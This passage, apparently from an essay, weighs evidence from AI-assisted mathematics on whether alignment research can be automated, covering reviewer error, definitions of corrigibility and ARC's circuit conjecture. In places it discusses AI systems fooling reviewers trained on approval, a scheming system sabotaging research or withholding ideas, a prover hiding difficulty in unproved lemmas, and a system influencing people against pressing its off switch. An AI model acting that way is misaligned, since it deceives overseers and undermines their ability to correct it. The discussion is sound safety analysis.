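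Some of the cases support him. Harwood and Gillen found the flaw in the first natural latents proof in far less time than it had taken to write. The Jacobian conjecture stood for decades, yet its counterexample is easy to check. But in both cases people were judging correctness. Specialists accept the Riemann proof as correct but still can't say how original it is.

The principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it has exceptions. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike discusses encryption, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the code. He claims only that evaluation is easier in academic research, including alignment. In a later post on X, he wrote that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. He gave this as the reason for having automated researchers study how people with limited knowledge can supervise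 more capable systems.

A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* raises a harder problem. If people select the strategies that look best to a reviewer, they also select strategies that fool the reviewer. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter:

- Suppose 1 in 1,000 proposals is sound, and a reviewer accepts every sound proposal and 1% of the others. The reviewer then accepts about 11 proposals, of which one is sound.
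- If training teaches the system to please the reviewer, so that 10% of unsound proposals pass, only about 1 in 100 accepted proposals is sound.
- A second reviewer who makes mistakes independently, at the original rate of 1%, would raise the sound share in the first case to about 10 in 11.

Adding reviewers is a good way to catch errors if their mistakes are independent, but the mistakes of NVIDIA's olympiad verifiers apparently were not. When reviewers all miss the same error, mathematicians can still check the proof in Lean, but alignment theorists usually can't check their arguments that way.

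### The ignorant client

Wentworth (2023) argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that the main bottleneck is the person who orders the work. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. A client who doesn't understand a subject can misread what the expert says, and may be unable to tell an expert from a confident amateur. Training an AI system on human approval has the same problem, because people who can't recognise expert thinking can't reliably reward it. Worst of all, the client may not notice that anything has gone wrong, and then repeated attempts won't fix it.

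Liam Price, an amateur, obtained the solution to Erdős Problem 1196 from a model. He needed little expertise of his own because Erdős had supplied a precise question and specialists could check the answer, so the case is weaker evidence against Wentworth's argument than it looks. The work on natural latents fits the argument better. Lorell was an expert client who knew the definitions and the target, and models helped him reach it.

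In a review published with the post, the reviewer replies that people can understand many ideas they could not have invented, so even a non-expert can get some value from an expert. Otherwise, someone who had solved alignment could never convince anyone else. The reviewer considers training AI systems to explain their answers as usefully as possible, but doubts that people could tell whether this training still worked on alignment research. Wentworth recommends that people learn more about alignment themselves, and expects even partial understanding to help.

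Alignment experts also disagree about which existing work is good, and Carlsmith asks who would then decide that an AI system had reached the level of a top human expert. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that companies can ultimately measure AI capabilities by revenue or by chip and electricity production, but people can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgement. If so, alignment research might be inherently harder to automate than work that makes AI more powerful.

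Carlsmith's best answer is that people can agree about the quality of work without agreeing about its conclusions. Philosophers who disagree about the big questions often agree that an argument is new or that an objection is strong. He still considers the remaining disagreement a reason for pessimism, and proposes experiments on how well people can judge work beyond their expertise. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce its recent results with the help of an AI system that had not seen those results.

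Mathematics would suit such experiments well. Judges could assess proofs without Lean, helped by AI systems arguing for and against each proof, and checking the proofs in Lean could then show how often the judges were right. This would measure one skill that alignment research needs, though the judges would be assessing proofs, not definitions.

### When nothing checks the answer

A correct theorem about the wrong definition can give false assurance. The person who extended the natural latents result to more variables noticed that his theorem wasn't the one he had intended to prove, and later fixed it. In a safety argument, people might not notice such a mistake until the system was in use. Carlsmith similarly argues that developers can repeat a failed training run, but may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed argument that a system is safe.

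Careful readers can reduce this risk by looking for absurd cases that satisfy a definition, and it helps that refutation takes little effort. But they could still miss some errors, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that such errors could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system unintentionally, even if the research agents did not intend to deceive anyone.

A system that intends to deceive is worse because it could sabotage its research or withhold good ideas. Lean makes a saboteur's proof about as safe to accept as anyone else's, provided that people chose the statement and inspected the axioms, but it offers no such protection for a definition or a research strategy. For this reason, Carlsmith is more optimistic about getting experimental and formally checkable work from untrustworthy systems than about getting conceptual work from them. He also thinks the first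 systems capable of expert alignment research may not scheme, and that research might detect or prevent scheming if they do.

*Returning to ARC* describes a milder version of the problem, in which systems aim to appear successful at their immediate task. Mathematics shows signs of this. AlphaProof Nexus, for example, hid the whole difficulty of a problem in helper lemmas. Lean catches this because it doesn't accept unproved lemmas, but a hurried human reader might miss it.

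### Two alignment problems, stage by stage

ARC's circuit conjecture and the search for a definition of corrigibility show where the evidence from mathematics applies. In both cases, someone has to pose the question, formalize it, prove something about it and then interpret the result.

#### Posing

People posed both the circuit conjecture and the question of corrigibility. The Alignment Research Center calls its belief in the circuit conjecture at least partly "load-bearing" for its wider agenda. Work on corrigibility started from the worry that a system might resist being switched off. The only mathematical evidence that applies to posing such questions is the limited record of AI-made conjectures, none of which is known to have opened a new field.

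#### Formalizing

The circuit conjecture took ARC three attempts. The team also had to decide what makes a coincidence outrageous. Hilton hopes to judge this by a statement's complexity instead of by mathematical taste. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck and need no explanation. A coincidence needs an explanation only if it is much less likely than that. The evidence that AI systems can refute conjectures applies here because it concerns finding flaws in exact statements.

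Corrigibility is harder to define. A definition could require that a system never make people less likely to press its off switch, which would exclude a system that persuades them never to use it. But this would also forbid the system from truthfully reporting that everything is going well, since good news makes people less likely to press the switch. A model could probably find this objection, and AI's record of refutations in mathematics is some evidence that it could. Repairing the definition requires deciding which kinds of influence are improper, and no mathematical result shows that AI can do that.

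#### Proving

The mathematical evidence is strongest at this stage. ARC's argument that it is hard to decide whether a circuit has the property P is a small example of what a proof checker can contribute. Given any circuit D that takes an n-bit input x and outputs yes or no, ARC constructs a reversible circuit that takes x and two more n-bit blocks, y and z. This new circuit leaves everything unchanged if D outputs yes on x, and flips every bit of z if D outputs no.

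An input that ends in n zeros keeps those zeros exactly when D outputs yes. So the new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs yes, and deciding whether a circuit ever outputs yes is a standard hard problem. The Alignment Research Center reverses this condition in a footnote, stating that P holds when D sometimes outputs yes. The error doesn't affect the conclusion about hardness, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of the sentence as written.

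The conjecture itself is a less typical target because it may be unprovable, and finding a convincing verifier would be more like building a framework than like writing the proofs AI has produced so far. An AI system could prove theorems about any definition of corrigibility people gave it, but the theorems would be only as relevant as the definition.

#### Interpreting

A verifier could satisfy the circuit conjecture even if its advice described no real structure in the circuit. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason, so a refutation would probably be more informative than a proof. A refutation might lead ARC to lose faith that neural networks are explainable and to change direction.

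Even a satisfying proof would cover only half of ARC's plan, which also needs a practical way to find explanations. According to *Returning to ARC*, if the plan fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC is hiring someone to lead the automation of its technical work, so it expects AI to speed up that work.

*AI for agent foundations etc*, a forum question from March 2026, suggests that AI systems could help with interpretation by explaining the key insights behind their theoretical results to skilled people. Tao used AI in explaining the Jacobian counterexample, which is evidence that AI systems can help explain a mathematical object. For corrigibility, however, interpretation means judging whether a real system has the property in the theorem and whether that property is what people wanted, and the mathematical record contains almost nothing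 comparable.

### Strength of the evidence by class of problem

The less of the formalizing people have already done, the less the mathematical record reveals about what AI could contribute.

| Class of problem | Examples | Mathematical evidence that applies | What it leaves open | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact statement awaiting proof or refutation | The circuit conjecture; the sum version of the natural latents conjecture | Lean-checked proofs and refutations of open conjectures, including the natural latents proof | Statements that may be unprovable, and whether the theorem matters for real systems | Strong for ordinary conjectures, weaker for the circuit conjecture |
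| Formal setting, but no agreement on the theorem | Heuristic estimators; whether training produces honest debaters | Counterexamples that eliminate candidate theorems, and faster proofs of their consequences | Which of the surviving theorems is worth proving | Moderate |
| No agreed formalization | Corrigibility; what it means for a system to have a goal | Refutations, where people can check the objection informally | Who or what supplies a good definition, and how to recognise it | Weak |
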